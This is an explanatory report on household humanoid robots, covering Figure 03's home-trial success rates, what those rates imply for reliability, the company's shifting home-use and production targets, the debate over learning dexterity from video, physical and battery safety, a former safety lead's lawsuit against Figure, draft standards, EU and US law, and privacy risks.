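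Tau chooses its customers from applicants, who are probably more curious about robots and more forgiving of them than their neighbours are. Gatsby picks at random from its waitlist, but everyone on it wanted a robot. 1X wanted footage of its early home stay, so it chose a filmmaker.

The number of completed visits is also weak evidence of how many went well, since it can include visits where the operator did nearly everything or the robot left a tap running. For each visit, Tau would need to publish how long the operator was in control, which chores the robot finished and whether the customer booked again at full price. Repeat bookings would be especially useful to know about because customers may book the first visit mostly out of curiosity.

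Figure's AI finished a chore without human help in 56% of attempts. Tau's couple of hundred cleanings show that some people will pay for a robot that still relies on that help.

### Figure's dates for home use

Figure has set several dates for getting its robots into homes. In February 2025, a week after the first Helix appeared, Adcock announced that alpha testing, an early trial of an unfinished product, would begin in homes that year. New Atlas' *Figure's humanoid robots will take on your household chores this year* (2025) reported that this was two years ahead of schedule, implying an original date of 2027. heise online's *Figure AI* added that the test would use Figure 02 and that the first robots would appear in homes in about 2027 at the earliest.

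By October 2025, the company had a new robot, Figure 03, and a later target date for home use. *Is Figure 03 the 'Model T' moment for robots?* (Harvey, 2025) reported that Adcock admitted Figure was "not there yet" on home use and hoped to succeed by 2026. During a visit by TIME journalists, the robot kept dropping laundry and couldn't pick it up again. Figure had finished building it only a week earlier, so some clumsiness was to be expected. TIME concluded that Figure 03 would not be ready for home use at release.

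Figure 03 did much better in the 30 rented homes in September 2026, but it was not left with a family.

In November, Adcock moved the date again, hoping for hours of chores in any home by about May 2027. The three targets differ, because a company can start an alpha test with a robot that is nowhere near ready for sale. Still, Adcock had hoped for a robot with this ability in 2026, and the new date falls in the same year as the original schedule. His earlier dates were too optimistic, which is a reason to expect this one to slip as well. But it may hold, because the robot measurably improved in 2026 and the new date was only about six months away when he gave it.

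Figure's production targets have been optimistic too. Harvey reported a plan to build 100,000 robots over four years. Figure finished 1,000 in about the first thirteen months, fewer than 80 a month. It would have to average roughly 2,800 a month for the remaining 35 months to meet the target.

Adcock's target of a robot that can do hours of chores by May 2027 doesn't include a date when households could order one. New Atlas, heise online and Harvey reported the earlier dates without a price for home buyers. Figure has published a success rate for its robot, but households can't order it. 1X has published a price and a delivery year for its robot, which still relied on operators in reviewers' tests.

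## How dependable a home robot must be

At the 56% success rate from the rented homes, a Figure 03 given three chores a day would fail at about nine of its 21 attempts each week. If the outcomes were independent, it would finish all three chores on about 18% of days (0.56³). Multiplying the separate scores for toys, towels and beds gives 17%. On about one day in 13, it would finish none of them.

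| Success rate per chore | Failures a week | Average time between failures | Days with all three chores done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 9.2 | 18 hours | 18% |
| 80% | 4.2 | 1.7 days | 51% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 3.3 days | 73% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 33 days | 97% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 11 months | 99.7% |

Raising the success rate from 56% to 90% would prevent about seven failures a week, but the owner would still find a chore unfinished about every three days. At 99%, failures would be about a month apart on average, but the chance of a 30-day month with no failures would still be only 40%.

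### Which failures matter to an owner

Figure's scoring is stricter than many owners would be. In the simple model of 14 independent toys, a robot that clears 40% of rooms leaves exactly one toy behind in another 38%. When it fails, it leaves about one and a half toys on the floor on average, which most people would pick up in a few seconds. The real failures were probably messier, since a safety stop halfway through leaves all the remaining toys where they were.

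An owner also has to check whether the robot finished. Suppose a chore takes *t* minutes by hand, the robot succeeds with probability *p*, and preparing and checking the work takes *c* minutes. If the owner has to redo every failed chore from the start, the robot saves an average of *pt* − *c* minutes. For a five-minute chore with a 56% success rate, that is 2.8 minutes minus the time spent handing over the basket and checking the result.

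The nine failures a week are an average across homes, and some households would have many more. Suppose the robot succeeds 82% of the time in half of homes and 30% in the other half, which is about as much clustering as in the earlier example (ρ = 0.28). The average success rate is still 56%, but households in the easier half would have about four failures a week and those in the harder half about fifteen. A company might be able to sell to the easier half first if it could identify those homes, perhaps by having the robot try a few chores before the sale.

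Clustering also makes second attempts less useful, because a robot that fails in a bedroom too cramped for it will usually fail there again. The 56% score already includes any retries within the time limit, although 爱范儿 argues that the score doesn't mean the robot will always fail, and compares it to a child who needs several tries to make a bed. If the owner told the robot to start the whole chore again after a failure, the success rate would rise to 81% if outcomes were independent, but only to 74% with the two kinds of home just described.

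An unfolded towel takes a minute to fix, but some failures do lasting damage, such as dropping a wine glass, which then has to be swept up and replaced. A robot doing three chores a day would do about 1,100 a year. If it broke something in one chore out of 100, it would cause about 11 breakages a year. At one in 1,000, it would cause about one a year.

Showing that a failure is that rare takes a lot of testing. If a robot completes *n* independent chores without breaking anything, its true breakage rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 chores without a breakage. At three chores a day, that is 2.7 years for one robot or ten days for 100 robots. By the same rule, Figure's 420 trials could have supported a claim of 99% success only if the robot had passed every one.

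### Range of chores

爱范儿's writer was disappointed that Figure tested only three chores, and wanted to see the robot clean mirrors, put away food and cook. The writer suggested that limited home trials would be more attractive if the robot could do ten to twelve chores with a success rate of 80% to 90%. That rate seems about right for a trial but too low for a product. An owner who asked for twelve chores a day at a 90% success rate would find at least one unfinished on 72% of days.

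In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, October 2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University writes that no robot can reliably do all of the laundry, which involves carrying the basket to the machine, sorting the clothes, taking them out, hanging them up, folding them and ironing them. A robot that did each of these six stages correctly 90% of the time would complete the whole job 53% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, the robot would need to do each stage correctly about 98% of the time.

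A household may not need a robot that does the whole laundry process. People load washing machines by hand and still find them worth buying, so a robot that only folded clothes could be useful if it folded them well. Doing the whole process matters more for a $20,000 humanoid, because the variety of things it can do is the main reason to pay that much.

Athletic feats are weak evidence of how dependable a robot would be in a home. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Fung points out that a running track is predictable, whereas a shirt may be inside out with one sleeve under another garment. GigaAI's Zhu Zheng told Shen and Du that developers can train many dance moves and flips in simulation, but a household robot has to interpret changing surroundings and plan its actions in them.

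爱范儿 also lists hazards that a rented home might not have, such as Lego on the rug, a charging cable between the sofa cushions or a pile of toys blocking the way. An owner would gain little from the robot if they had to tidy up before it could start.

### Speed

In the tidying clip that 智东西 describes, the robot finished in about a minute and a half, or six to seven seconds a toy if the room contained the 13 to 15 toys used in the test. Folding each towel took more than a minute. At that pace, the robot could still fold nearly 200 towels in four hours, far more than a household needs in a day.

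Speed matters less at home than on an assembly line, because nobody is waiting for the next towel and the owner may be out. It matters more when someone is using the room or wants breakfast before work. A robot that takes ten minutes to fold one garment may also run out of battery before it starts on the bedroom.

### The 200-hour parcel run

Figure's best evidence of endurance comes from sorting packages. In May 2026, Figure 03 robots running Helix 02 stood at a conveyor belt, found the barcodes and placed each package with its barcode facing the belt. According to Glitchwire, roboticist Scott Walter had argued that humanoids would be of limited use until they could match human speed and work an eight-hour shift without intervention.

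Figure planned one such shift and kept extending it. heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that three robots handled 249,560 packages in 200 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds. In an earlier ten-hour contest, a Figure 03 was nearly as fast as a human intern, averaging 2.83 seconds a package to the intern's 2.79.

Adcock reported no failures in the 200 hours, but according to heise the robots dropped some packages on the floor and placed others badly. Figure did not disclose how often this happened, according to Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026). The same article reports that roboticist Ayanna Howard pointed to the placement errors and called the demonstration closer to a "science project" than to technology ready for full-scale use. It also mentions an unconfirmed breakage rate of 0.3%. A parcel depot might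 tolerate that, but at that rate a home robot that handled two dozen dishes a day would break about one every two weeks.

A household's Figure 03 would have the same motors, hands and computers as the robots in that run, so the endurance of those parts matters to a buyer. But 200 hours is a short test of hardware. If breakdowns occur at a constant average rate, a group of robots that breaks down once every 67 hours has about a 5% chance of running 200 hours without one. The run therefore rules out very frequent breakdowns, but not one every couple of months in a robot that works an hour a day.

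The work was also much easier to sustain than housework. The packages came to the robots, which repeated one task and did not have to squeeze past a bed. Each robot ran for about four hours on a charge, and when its battery ran low, another took over while it recharged. Glitchwire reports that a robot with a fault would walk to maintenance and another would replace it. A household with one robot has no replacement, so the robot's chores would have to wait until someone repaired it.

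Helix also reset automatically when a robot got stuck or met a situation too different from its training. A reset at a conveyor might delay the next package by a few seconds, but a robot that reset in a bedroom would then have to deal with a duvet it had pulled halfway across the mattress.

The 30-home test shows how different the two settings are. The 420 trials took at most about 72 hours, the sum of their time limits, and 183 of them failed. That is an average of at least one unfinished chore for every 24 minutes of work.

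### Wear

Figure's BMW pilot provides a longer record, about 1,250 hours, but for an older robot, Figure 02. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* identifies the forearm as the part that failed most. The forearm contains a wrist that moves in three directions, in a small space that is hard to cool. For Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist and connected the wrist's motor controllers directly to the main computer.

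The redesign addressed a known weakness, but Figure called the hardware failures "minimal" without giving a count. A home robot that did an hour of chores a day for five years would run for about 1,800 hours, more hours than the whole BMW pilot. It would also have to withstand spilled drinks and pet hair, which a robot loading sheet metal does not face.

In the factory pilot, Figure's targets were more than 99% of loads placed accurately per shift and no interventions. A load counted as accurate only if the robot placed all three metal parts correctly. Some reports could give the impression that the robots met these targets, but Assembly Magazine notes that Figure did not publish data on how well they did. Even at 99% accuracy, the roughly 30,000 loads in the pilot would have included about 300 errors, in a factory with staff nearby to correct them.

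### Recovering and knowing when to stop

Fung suggests judging robots by whether they detect their mistakes and recover without human help, and by how long they work before someone has to step in. Figure's videos show its robot recovering from a missed grasp, but the company has not published the average time between interventions. Remote operators in current products make that time harder to measure, because an owner may never know that someone stepped in.

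A robot also needs to recognise when to give up. Without a time limit like the one in Figure's test, it might keep reaching for a toy wedged behind the sofa until its battery ran out. With nine failures a week, the owner would get nine messages if the robot stopped and reported each failure accurately, but would have to check all 21 chores if it could not detect its failures.

A robot that succeeded 80% of the time and always detected its failures might be easier to live with than one that succeeded 90% of the time but didn't always detect them. Figure's automatic reset suggests that its software can detect at least some unfamiliar situations, but nobody has published how often a household humanoid correctly reports that it has failed. Li Yonglu, an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University whom Shen and Du cite, says that robots still struggle with judgement and reasoning as well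 as movement.

### Whether video can teach dexterity

Adcock expects data and computing to close the gap, and calls them Figure's biggest bottleneck in getting a humanoid into every home, according to 爱范儿. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the most detailed argument against this approach in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, a year before Helix 2.5. Brooks co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners and now has a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial interest in doubting legged ones.

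Brooks accepts that computers learned speech, images and language from huge datasets, but he argues that in each case engineers first put the raw signal into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using methods that came partly from work on telephone networks. There is no comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch.

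People depend on touch when they use their hands. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hand, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In one experiment, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Ordinary video doesn't record what a person's fingers feel, so Brooks concludes that a robot can't learn dexterity from video alone.

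In a comment on the essay, a manipulation researcher who signed as Oliver drew nearly the opposite lesson from the match experiment. The woman had relied on touch all her life, yet she found a way to manage without it in about 20 seconds. Oliver expected that with practice she would become almost as good as before. He added that robot hands made of flexible materials can handle objects robustly without sensors. He still agreed with Brooks's overall view of humanoids.

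Another reader pointed out that sceptics had once thought computers could not master language from text alone, without experience of the things words refer to. Language models proved them wrong, and the reader suggested that video might do the same for dexterity. But the reader also acknowledged that there was no internet-sized collection of dexterity data, and that mistakes cause more harm in the physical world. Index has since weakened the objection about data, but not the one about harm.

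Figure 03 has fingertip sensors as well as vision, so Figure's task-specific robot recordings can include some touch, unlike videos of people. Brooks would probably reply that a few sensors are a poor substitute for the 1,000 receptors in each human fingertip.

Helix 2.5 does not settle this dispute, because its chores require little fine touch. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, had already observed that a robot can fold towels with a simple pinch, checking its grip by sight and placing its hands only to within one to three centimetres. Picking up toys and pulling up a duvet are probably similar. Holson's proposed challenges would be a better test. One is to hang up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out and fasten at least one button. Another is for the robot to clean peanut butter off its own hand.

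If Brooks is right, more video should improve tidying and bed-making but help little with buttons. Developers could test this by measuring success on both kinds of chore as Index grows.

### How far more data could go

Others doubt the approach for broader reasons. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, calls the idea that more training data is the answer fundamentally flawed, according to Newsroom America's October 2026 summary of an MIT Technology Review article. AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that methods that worked for language do not work for robotics. At Davos in January 2026, he said no company building humanoids had any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful.

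Pretraining Helix 2.5 on human video, much as language models are pretrained on text, raised its success rate in unfamiliar homes from 8% to 56%. That result is hard to reconcile with the view that the method doesn't work for robots at all. It is still consistent with a weaker version of LeCun's argument, in which the method helps but its gains level off before a robot is dependable enough to sell.

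Figure's scaling experiment measured prediction error, not finished chores, so it can't show where progress would level off. Figure plans to expand its data a hundredfold, which is about 6.6 doublings. For that expansion to raise success from 56% to 90%, each doubling would have to remove 20% of the remaining failures. To reach 99%, each would have to remove 43%. At 20% per doubling, reaching 99% would take about 17 doublings, or more than 100,000 times as much data.

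Nobody has measured that rate for Helix. A disappointing rate would not prove that the robots could not improve, because new methods or better hands could reduce failures without more data. But more video will not help a robot fit into a gap beside a bed that is too narrow for it.

### Forecasts

The forecasts differ by a decade or more, partly because they are about different achievements.

| Who | When | Forecast |
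|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | March 2025 | The problem is "a few" years from a solution, not five |
| Rodney Brooks | September 2025 | More than ten years until the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | January 2026 | Humanoids match human-level ability in 2026 |
| Rodney Brooks | January 2018, reviewed in mid-2026 | A robot that can get around almost any US home: expensive product no earlier than 2030, affordable one no earlier than 2035 |
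| Elon Musk, Tesla | Reported October 2026 | Public sales of Optimus possible by the end of 2027 |
| Brett Adcock, Figure | November 2026 | Hopes for hours of chores in any home by about May 2027 |

Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* contrasts Huang's 2025 forecast with Brooks's to show how much experts disagree. The deadline in Huang's later forecast is less than a month away, and a robot that leaves 44% of simple chores unfinished is far below human ability. Nvidia sells the chips that robot companies use for training, so Huang benefits when others share his optimism.

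Wang Xingxing, who runs Unitree, has a similar incentive but was more cautious. A 华尔街见闻 headline from 20 August 2026 quotes him as conceding that putting the robots to practical use "still needs time". Unitree's shares fell more than 18% that day, their second on the market. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, September 2026) says that robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT that ordinary people can try for themselves, so they have to rely on demonstration videos, which might show the one success in 100 attempts. Figure's published counts are a good answer to the complaint about selective videos, but they don't let anyone outside the company try the robot.

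In mid-2026, Brooks warned in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that even his own dates for a home robot might be too optimistic. He had seen no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could handle the steps, clutter and narrow gaps of almost any US home. He wrote that the "homes" in humanoid videos were movie sets with wide, clear walkways and no people.

Figure's test a few weeks later addressed part of that criticism, since the robots worked in real, furnished homes and got through some tight spaces. But none of the chores involved climbing stairs, and the homes had no families in them. Brooks's dates are the earliest he thinks possible, so only an earlier arrival would prove them wrong.

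Adcock and Brooks could both be right, because Brooks's dates are for products. A robot that could do hours of chores in 2027 might still break down too often, or need too much human help, to sell at a profit before 2030.

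## Physical safety, privacy and the rules for sale

A company can sell a household humanoid in the United States without a regulator's approval. In the European Union, it must first document that the robot meets binding safety requirements, and for some machines an outside body must check this. In practice, a maker in either place needs to identify how the robot could hurt someone, reduce each risk and test whether the precautions work. In mid-2026, standards bodies were still drafting detailed guidance for home robots.

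### Falls

A two-legged humanoid stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance. Aaron Prather, a standards specialist interviewed by MIT Technology Review, calls such robots "dynamically stable". A walking robot may fall over if its motors lose power, while a robot on a wide wheeled base will usually stay standing.

Treating a falling robot as a rigid pole gives a rough estimate of how hard it could land. A robot of mass *m* and height *L* would release *mgL*/2 of energy (*g* is the acceleration due to gravity), and the top of its head would reach the floor at √(3*gL*). For a robot of 61 kg and 173 cm, that is about 520 joules and 7 metres a second. A 10 kg weight dropped from just over five metres would release the same energy. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the fall would take about 1.2 seconds, which gives an older person little time to step away. A real robot's knees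 would probably buckle, so it could land more gently.

For robots of the same proportions, the energy released in a fall rises with the fourth power of height, because a taller robot is heavier and also falls further. A robot 137 cm tall, the height of Tau's, would release about 40% as much energy as one 173 cm tall.

Edwards (2025), in *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*, reports that Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from any full-size walking robot until someone designs a much safer one. Few bedrooms have that much space, so a family following this advice would have to leave the room while the robot made the bed.

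Makers of legged robots expect falls. OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are learning to fall well* quotes Pras Velagapudi, Agility Robotics' technology chief, as saying that falls are part of learning to operate for a long time in real environments. Falls may be acceptable in a warehouse that keeps people out of the robot's way. For a home, a maker would need to show how often the robot falls and that it can avoid landing on someone.

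### Hands, hot water and bad decisions

A robot can also injure someone while standing steady. Its elbow or knee can trap a child's finger as the joint closes. Padding softens a blow, but a motor that keeps pushing can still crush a trapped finger, so the robot also needs to limit its force or detect resistance and let go.

Dropped and hot objects are harder to guard against, because the danger depends on what the robot is holding and who is nearby. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, gives the example of hot water, which is fine to pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. In it, George Pappas argues that a robot needs the judgement to recognise when something in the room makes a reasonable request dangerous. A force limit would not prevent this kind of burn, because a robot can pour hot water using little force.

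One precaution is to put a simpler computer in charge of safety. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes adding one to Digit, the company's warehouse humanoid, to step in if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. Such a computer can enforce limits on speed or force, but it would struggle to judge whether a mug is too close to a cat.

### Why cutting the power can make things worse

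The usual emergency stop on a factory machine, called a category 0 stop, cuts the power at once. A robot arm bolted to the floor will normally come to rest safely, but Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that cutting power to a walking humanoid can cause a fall more dangerous than the problem that prompted the stop.

In a category 1 stop, the robot comes to a controlled halt before its motors lose power. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that Digit now has an emergency switch that works this way. According to FutureParty, which cites The Information, Digit crouches when it detects a possible safety problem and lies in a fetal position when it powers off.

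An earlier version of Agility's Digit had its safety controller outside the robot, and Digit fell if communication between the two failed. Engineers had added the controller to reduce risk, but it created a new one. Agility therefore moved the safety computer on board and programmed Digit to come to a controlled stop if it loses contact.

A controlled stop still requires the robot to balance for another second or two, which it may not be able to do if the fault is in a leg or in the balance software. On Figure 03, a neural network called System 0 does the balancing. A maker would have to show what happens when the balancing system fails, as well as when the robot misunderstands an instruction.

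Even a working stop may not suit every emergency. If a robot has trapped someone's arm, holding its position could prolong the injury, and crouching could bring it down on a child beside its legs. FutureParty notes a debate about whether an accessible stop button is the safest option. An owner reaching for a button on the robot's back is also standing where it might fall.

### What Figure has done

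Figure added padding and a textile cover to Figure 03 and made it less bulky and 9% lighter than Figure 02. The lower mass helps only a little, because it reduces the energy of a fall from a given height by the same 9%.

The new motors can also move twice as fast, which Figure presents as an advantage for commercial work. An arm moving at double the speed has four times the kinetic energy, or about 3.6 times if its mass is also cut by 9%. Software could limit the speed in homes, but Figure's announcement includes no such limit and no measurements of impact force.

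Figure has published much more about the battery. It holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours, about as much as four or five electric-bike batteries, and sits in the robot's torso. The main danger is thermal runaway, in which a damaged or faulty cell heats itself faster than it can cool and may set off the cells next to it. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* describes sensors and fuses that prevent overcharging and short circuits, insulation between the cells, and a vent designed to keep flames inside the pack. Engineers heated one cell until it failed, and no flame came out of the pack. Figure also says the pack can survive a one-metre drop onto concrete, whatever angle it lands at.

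Figure 03's battery has passed UN38.3, a set of tests for transporting lithium batteries, but this is limited evidence that it would be safe to charge at home for years. UL2271, a standard written for light electric vehicles, is more relevant, and Figure worked with a testing laboratory to adapt it for a humanoid. Its 23 primary tests cover mechanical stress, temperature and repeated charging, among other things. However, Figure's post describes UL certification as "in process" in one place and as already achieved in another.

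Drawing on lessons from fires in early electric scooters and bikes, the engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) recommends considering the heat load that charging places on ordinary outlets and whether charging areas need fire protection. Figure 03 charges at 2 kilowatts. At 120 volts, that is nearly 17 amps before losses, more than the 15 amps that many American household circuits can supply, so some owners might need a different circuit or a slower charge.

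### The lawsuit by Figure's former head of product safety

Robert Gruendel, a former Amazon Robotics safety engineer, led a centre that Figure set up to make humanoids safer around people. The centre was to test the robots' stability, navigation and ability to detect humans, according to Digital Watch's *Figure AI tackles workplace safety for robots*. Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reports that Figure fired Gruendel in September 2025, days after what his lawyers call his "most direct and documented safety complaints". He sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

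Gruendel alleges that he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the filing, says this allegation concerns tests of Figure 02, not the newer Figure 03. Gruendel also claims that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in a steel refrigerator door.

Gruendel also alleges that Figure dismissed several of his concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He had prepared a safety plan for prospective investors, and Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing* reports his allegation that the company weakened it after a major funding round. He is seeking damages and a jury trial.

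Figure denies the claims. It says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will fight the case in court, according to The Rundown Robotics. No ruling or settlement had become public by early December 2026, so the allegations remain unproved, and the stage of the case is unclear.

The skull claim is physically plausible, since many machines that can lift 20 kg could seriously injure someone if they moved fast enough. For a buyer, it matters more whether Figure 03 can reliably keep its force below a harmful level near people. A verdict might not settle that, because the suit is about whether Figure fired Gruendel unlawfully. Published impact measurements from an outside laboratory would be better evidence.

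### Documented incidents and the 30-home test

The incidents on record are mostly falls and damage to property. Agility has acknowledged that Digit fell when it lost contact with its safety controller. A Tau robot knocked things over in a reporter's apartment, and the humanoid that lived with the historian smashed crockery. A Figure robot is also alleged to have gashed a refrigerator, but no one has yet produced evidence of this in court. A household robot could foreseeably scald someone, crush fingers or fall on a child, but none of the accounts of home visits discussed here includes an injury to a customer.

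Even if no one had been hurt in Tau's roughly 200 visits, the true injury rate could still be as high as one in 67 visits, at 95% confidence. Tau also had an operator available and an adult at home on each visit, so the record would be weak evidence of how safe an autonomous robot is when alone with an older person.

Figure's test is also weak evidence about injuries. Figure counted safety stops as failures without listing them separately, so anywhere from none to all 183 of the failures (44% of trials) could have been safety stops. For tidying toys, as many as 84 of 140 trials could have ended in one.

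The 237 successes show that the robot can finish a chore in an unfamiliar home without staff deciding they had to stop it. That number depends partly on how readily staff stepped in, because a cautious supervisor would stop more trials than a relaxed one. The chores involved nothing hot or sharp. Assessing safety would require Figure to publish every stop, fall and unintended contact, and how close people were at the time.

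### Standards for home robots

A standard is a technical document that a maker can choose to follow unless a law or contract requires it. Laws tend to state the goal, such as preventing injury from moving parts, and standards explain in detail how to reach it.

| Rule | What it covers | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, including those for personal use | Voluntary | 2014 edition; its replacement was a final draft in June 2026 |
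| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industrial workplaces | Voluntary | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| IEC 63682 | Indoor household robots | Voluntary | Draft for vote in May 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery, except some household appliances | Binding | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security of products with digital components | Binding | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 |
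| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Consumer products | Binding | In force |
| US product liability law | Injuries from defective products | Binding, through the courts | In force; varies by state |

ISO 13482 is the safety standard that most closely fits a household humanoid. The 2014 edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, covers "mobile servant robots" for users of any age or capability. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) decided in 2021 to revise it. The new version, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, also covers commercial service robots and addresses the conditions for physical contact with people. It was awaiting formal approval in June 2026.

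IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports an objection from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea. Lee says the revision addresses hazards and risk assessment but sets no limits, proposes no testing methods and has no enforcement mechanism for the complexities of people and robots working together. Governments normally handle enforcement, so its absence from a voluntary standard is unsurprising. Makers can find some test methods in a companion report on personal care robots, listed in iTeh's *ISO/TC 299/WG 2*. Some of its tests apply to all types and others only to mobile or wearable ones. The missing limits are more serious, because two makers could follow the same process and settle on very different forces as safe for a child.

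ISO 25785-1 addresses balance in industrial robots that could become unstable without power. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the standard to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for household robots. A maker could still use the standard's methods for testing falls and stops, but complying with it would not establish that a robot is safe near people without training or protective shoes, such as toddlers.

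IEC 63682 treats the robot as an electrical appliance. *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, describes a draft covering indoor household robots, including battery-powered ones. The public could object to the draft until 15 July 2026, according to VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026).

IEC's *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (2025) is a finished standard for testing household robots, but it does not fill the gap. It explicitly excludes safety and covers only robots on wheels or tracks, although Figure 03 would fit its limits on height (1.75 metres) and speed (1.5 metres a second).

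IEEE (2025), an engineering association, warned about this patchwork in a report on humanoid standards. Humanoids combine features of nearly every existing type of robot, so separate committees could write conflicting requirements for the same machine.

### European and American law

The EU Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006. Before selling a machine it covers, the maker must assess the risks, meet the essential safety requirements, keep technical documents as proof and apply the CE mark. Makers can check most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess systems that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to perform safety functions.

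It is less clear whether that rule would cover a network like Helix if its weights stayed fixed after sale. A maker might avoid the question by running the safety functions on a separate conventional computer, as Agility did.

The Regulation also excludes household appliances that EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover, so a maker would have to establish whether a humanoid with Wi-Fi falls under that exclusion. The robot would have to meet binding safety rules either way. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists both the old directive and the new Regulation as related to the revised ISO 13482. That standard is voluntary, but makers would have a strong reason to follow it if the EU formally cited it in its Official Journal, because they would then be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

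The Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires makers to design products to resist cyberattacks and to fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. They must report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours. For robots, these rules also matter for physical safety, because an attacker who takes control of a robot can move its arms.

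The United States relies more on action after a product goes on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission does not approve most products in advance, but companies must report within 24 hours if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the agency can seek a recall. An injured customer can also sue under state law, typically by arguing that the robot had a manufacturing defect, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. Following a voluntary standard can help a company's defence but does not guarantee success.

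Remote operation complicates liability. If a robot scalds someone, the cause might be a sensor, the neural network, a connection delay or the operator's mistake. The company may be responsible in each case, but on different legal grounds, and an injured person would need the robot's logs to find out which applied. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules treat software as a product and let courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence.

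### Cameras, microphones and remote operators

Figure 03's palm cameras can see inside cupboards and drawers, which a fixed security camera cannot, and a microphone lets people talk to it. The robot can send data at 10 gigabits a second, which Figure says lets its whole fleet upload terabytes for continuous learning. A terabyte would take about 13 minutes to send at that speed, but about 22 hours over a home connection that uploads at 100 megabits a second.

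These capabilities don't establish what data from a customer's home Figure would keep, but makers have a commercial reason to keep a lot. Sacra's investment report *Figure 03 Brings Humanoids Home* argues that homes provide much more varied training data, which raises the value of every robot in use. The owner may agree to let the maker keep this data in return for a better robot, but a visiting friend or a child has had no say.

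Remote operation also lets a person watch the home live. When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, it promised that operators would connect only with the owner's approval, that owners could mark rooms as off limits, and that software could blur people in the operator's view. These protections are sensible, but an owner cannot easily verify them. Blurring may also make the robot less safe if it hides where a child's hand is.

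Privacy failures have already happened with simpler machines. In 2022, it emerged that contractors labelling images from test versions of the Roomba vacuum had shared some of them on social media, including one of a woman on a toilet. iRobot, the maker, said the people in the test had agreed to be recorded, but their consent did not prevent a leak by workers who had access to the images.

Hacking is a separate risk. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots, including humanoids, that could let a nearby attacker take full control of them. Tau builds on Unitree hardware but uses its own computers, so its robots may not have the flaw.

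### Would people accept one?

GigaAI's 2,000 messages and Tau's waiting list show that some people want a humanoid at home, but both include only people who came forward. A survey of the general population gives a better idea of how many don't want one. In 2017, the Pew Research Center asked 4,135 American adults about a robot that could care for an older person, and 59% said they would not want one for themselves or a relative. The robot was imaginary, and the survey took place years before anyone could order NEO, so the percentage may well have changed. The question was also about personal care, and people who would refuse that from a robot might still accept one for chores such as folding laundry.
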